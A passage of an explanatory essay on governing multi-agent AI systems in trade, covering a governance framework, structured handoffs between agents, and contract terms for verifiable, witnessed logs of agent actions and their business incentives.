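Contracts can add duties that the law leaves out, but only if the firms agree on rules before their agents trade. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of shared control over agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared this framework for the Australian government, which has not committed to adopting it.

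| Level | Who sets the rules | What this means for logs |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | Supplier can impose one log format on all its own agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | Buyer, Supplier and Carrier can agree on receipts, witnesses and inspections |
| Open environments | No central authority, though participants may adopt shared standards | Buyer may have to rely on public logs when it meets an unknown supplier |

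The last column applies the framework to the example. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can misjudge its level. Supplier may design its sales agent for human customers and assume it controls the whole system. If a customer uses an agent to place the order, Supplier's system includes an agent it does not govern, and controls designed for one organisation may no longer be enough.

They also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a booking agent receives a vague request for a trip to Sydney and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. An empty field for the departure airport would have made the agent stop and ask. A compulsory field for "pieces" or "packs of ten" could prevent the mistake with the 4,000 units. They also suggest logging both the message and what the agent inferred from it, which would help locate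 the error if the agent still guessed.

The framework helps less against fraud because Reid and colleagues do not examine cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. If a manager at Supplier edits the log after the complaint, Buyer needs outside evidence and a contract that specifies what happens next.

### Contract terms that fill the gaps

Buyer and Supplier could agree on terms like these:

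| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What must each firm log? | Every order, correction, acceptance and booking, with quantity and unit in separate fields |
| Who chooses and pays for the witnesses? | Both firms approve every witness and split the cost |
| Who may inspect the records? | An independent auditor, within five working days of a written request |
| How long must the firms keep them? | Until the deadline for legal claims has passed, subject to data protection law |
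| What happens if a log fails to verify? | The firm that kept it must prove the disputed facts by other means |
| What about other firms? | Supplier must get receipts from Carrier and share them with Buyer |

With four witnesses and three required signatures, two dishonest witnesses are enough to support conflicting histories. The contract should therefore not let a firm choose two witnesses on its own.

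Outside evidence can be cheap. At the rates in the Agent Flight Recorder experiment, anchoring a log every ten minutes on a layer 2 costs about $120 a year. At $5 each, the 3,600 extra units are worth $18,000. Changing the software and answering inspection requests would probably cost more than the anchors.

Inspection rights should include a machine-readable copy of the log. Help Net Security calculates that reading the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion at one a minute would take twelve days without a break. An auditor with that copy could check all the hashes quickly and then focus on the disputed entries.

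The rule for failed verification matters most in a dispute. Shifting the burden of proof to the firm whose log fails is fairer than making that firm lose automatically. Automatic loss would punish honest firms for disk faults and give their opponents a reason to cause damage. If Supplier's log failed, Supplier could still win with Buyer's signed order or Carrier's weighbridge reading, but it could not rely on the damaged entry. The contract should limit the penalty to the records affected and require firms to report outages promptly. It should also apply the same rule to missing records, because otherwise Supplier would do better to delete an entry than to alter it.

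These terms bind only the firms that accept them. Buyer may have no contract with Carrier, so Supplier's freight contract has to require Carrier to issue receipts and allow Supplier to share them. A court may decide how much weight to give the evidence, whatever the contract provides.

### Why a firm might accept or refuse

Kuan argues that vendors adopt verifiable logs because they help close sales. When a customer's security team asks what an agent did with its data, the vendor can give them a log they can test instead of a written assurance. Kuan also reports that insurers are starting to ask about such logs. Both claims come from someone who sells the idea, but the claim about sales is plausible where customers already demand security reviews.

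A reliable log also protects an honest firm. If Buyer wrongly claims to have ordered 400 units, Buyer's signed order for 4,000 could quickly clear Supplier. The log could also help Supplier find errors in its software before another customer complains.

The same log can prove that Supplier was at fault. It gives customers, regulators and opposing lawyers a detailed account of mistakes that Supplier might otherwise have settled quietly. It can also expose trade secrets, and if agents may not act without a record, an outage of the logging system stops sales. Supplier has another reason to wait because the standards are unfinished and it may have to replace whatever it builds now. Large customers could each insist on a different format, which would be particularly expensive for a small supplier.

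Supplier is also worse off if it adopts receipts and Buyer does not, because its receipts give Buyer evidence against it, while Buyer's unsigned orders give Supplier little in return. Supplier therefore has good reason to insist that both firms start signing on the same day.
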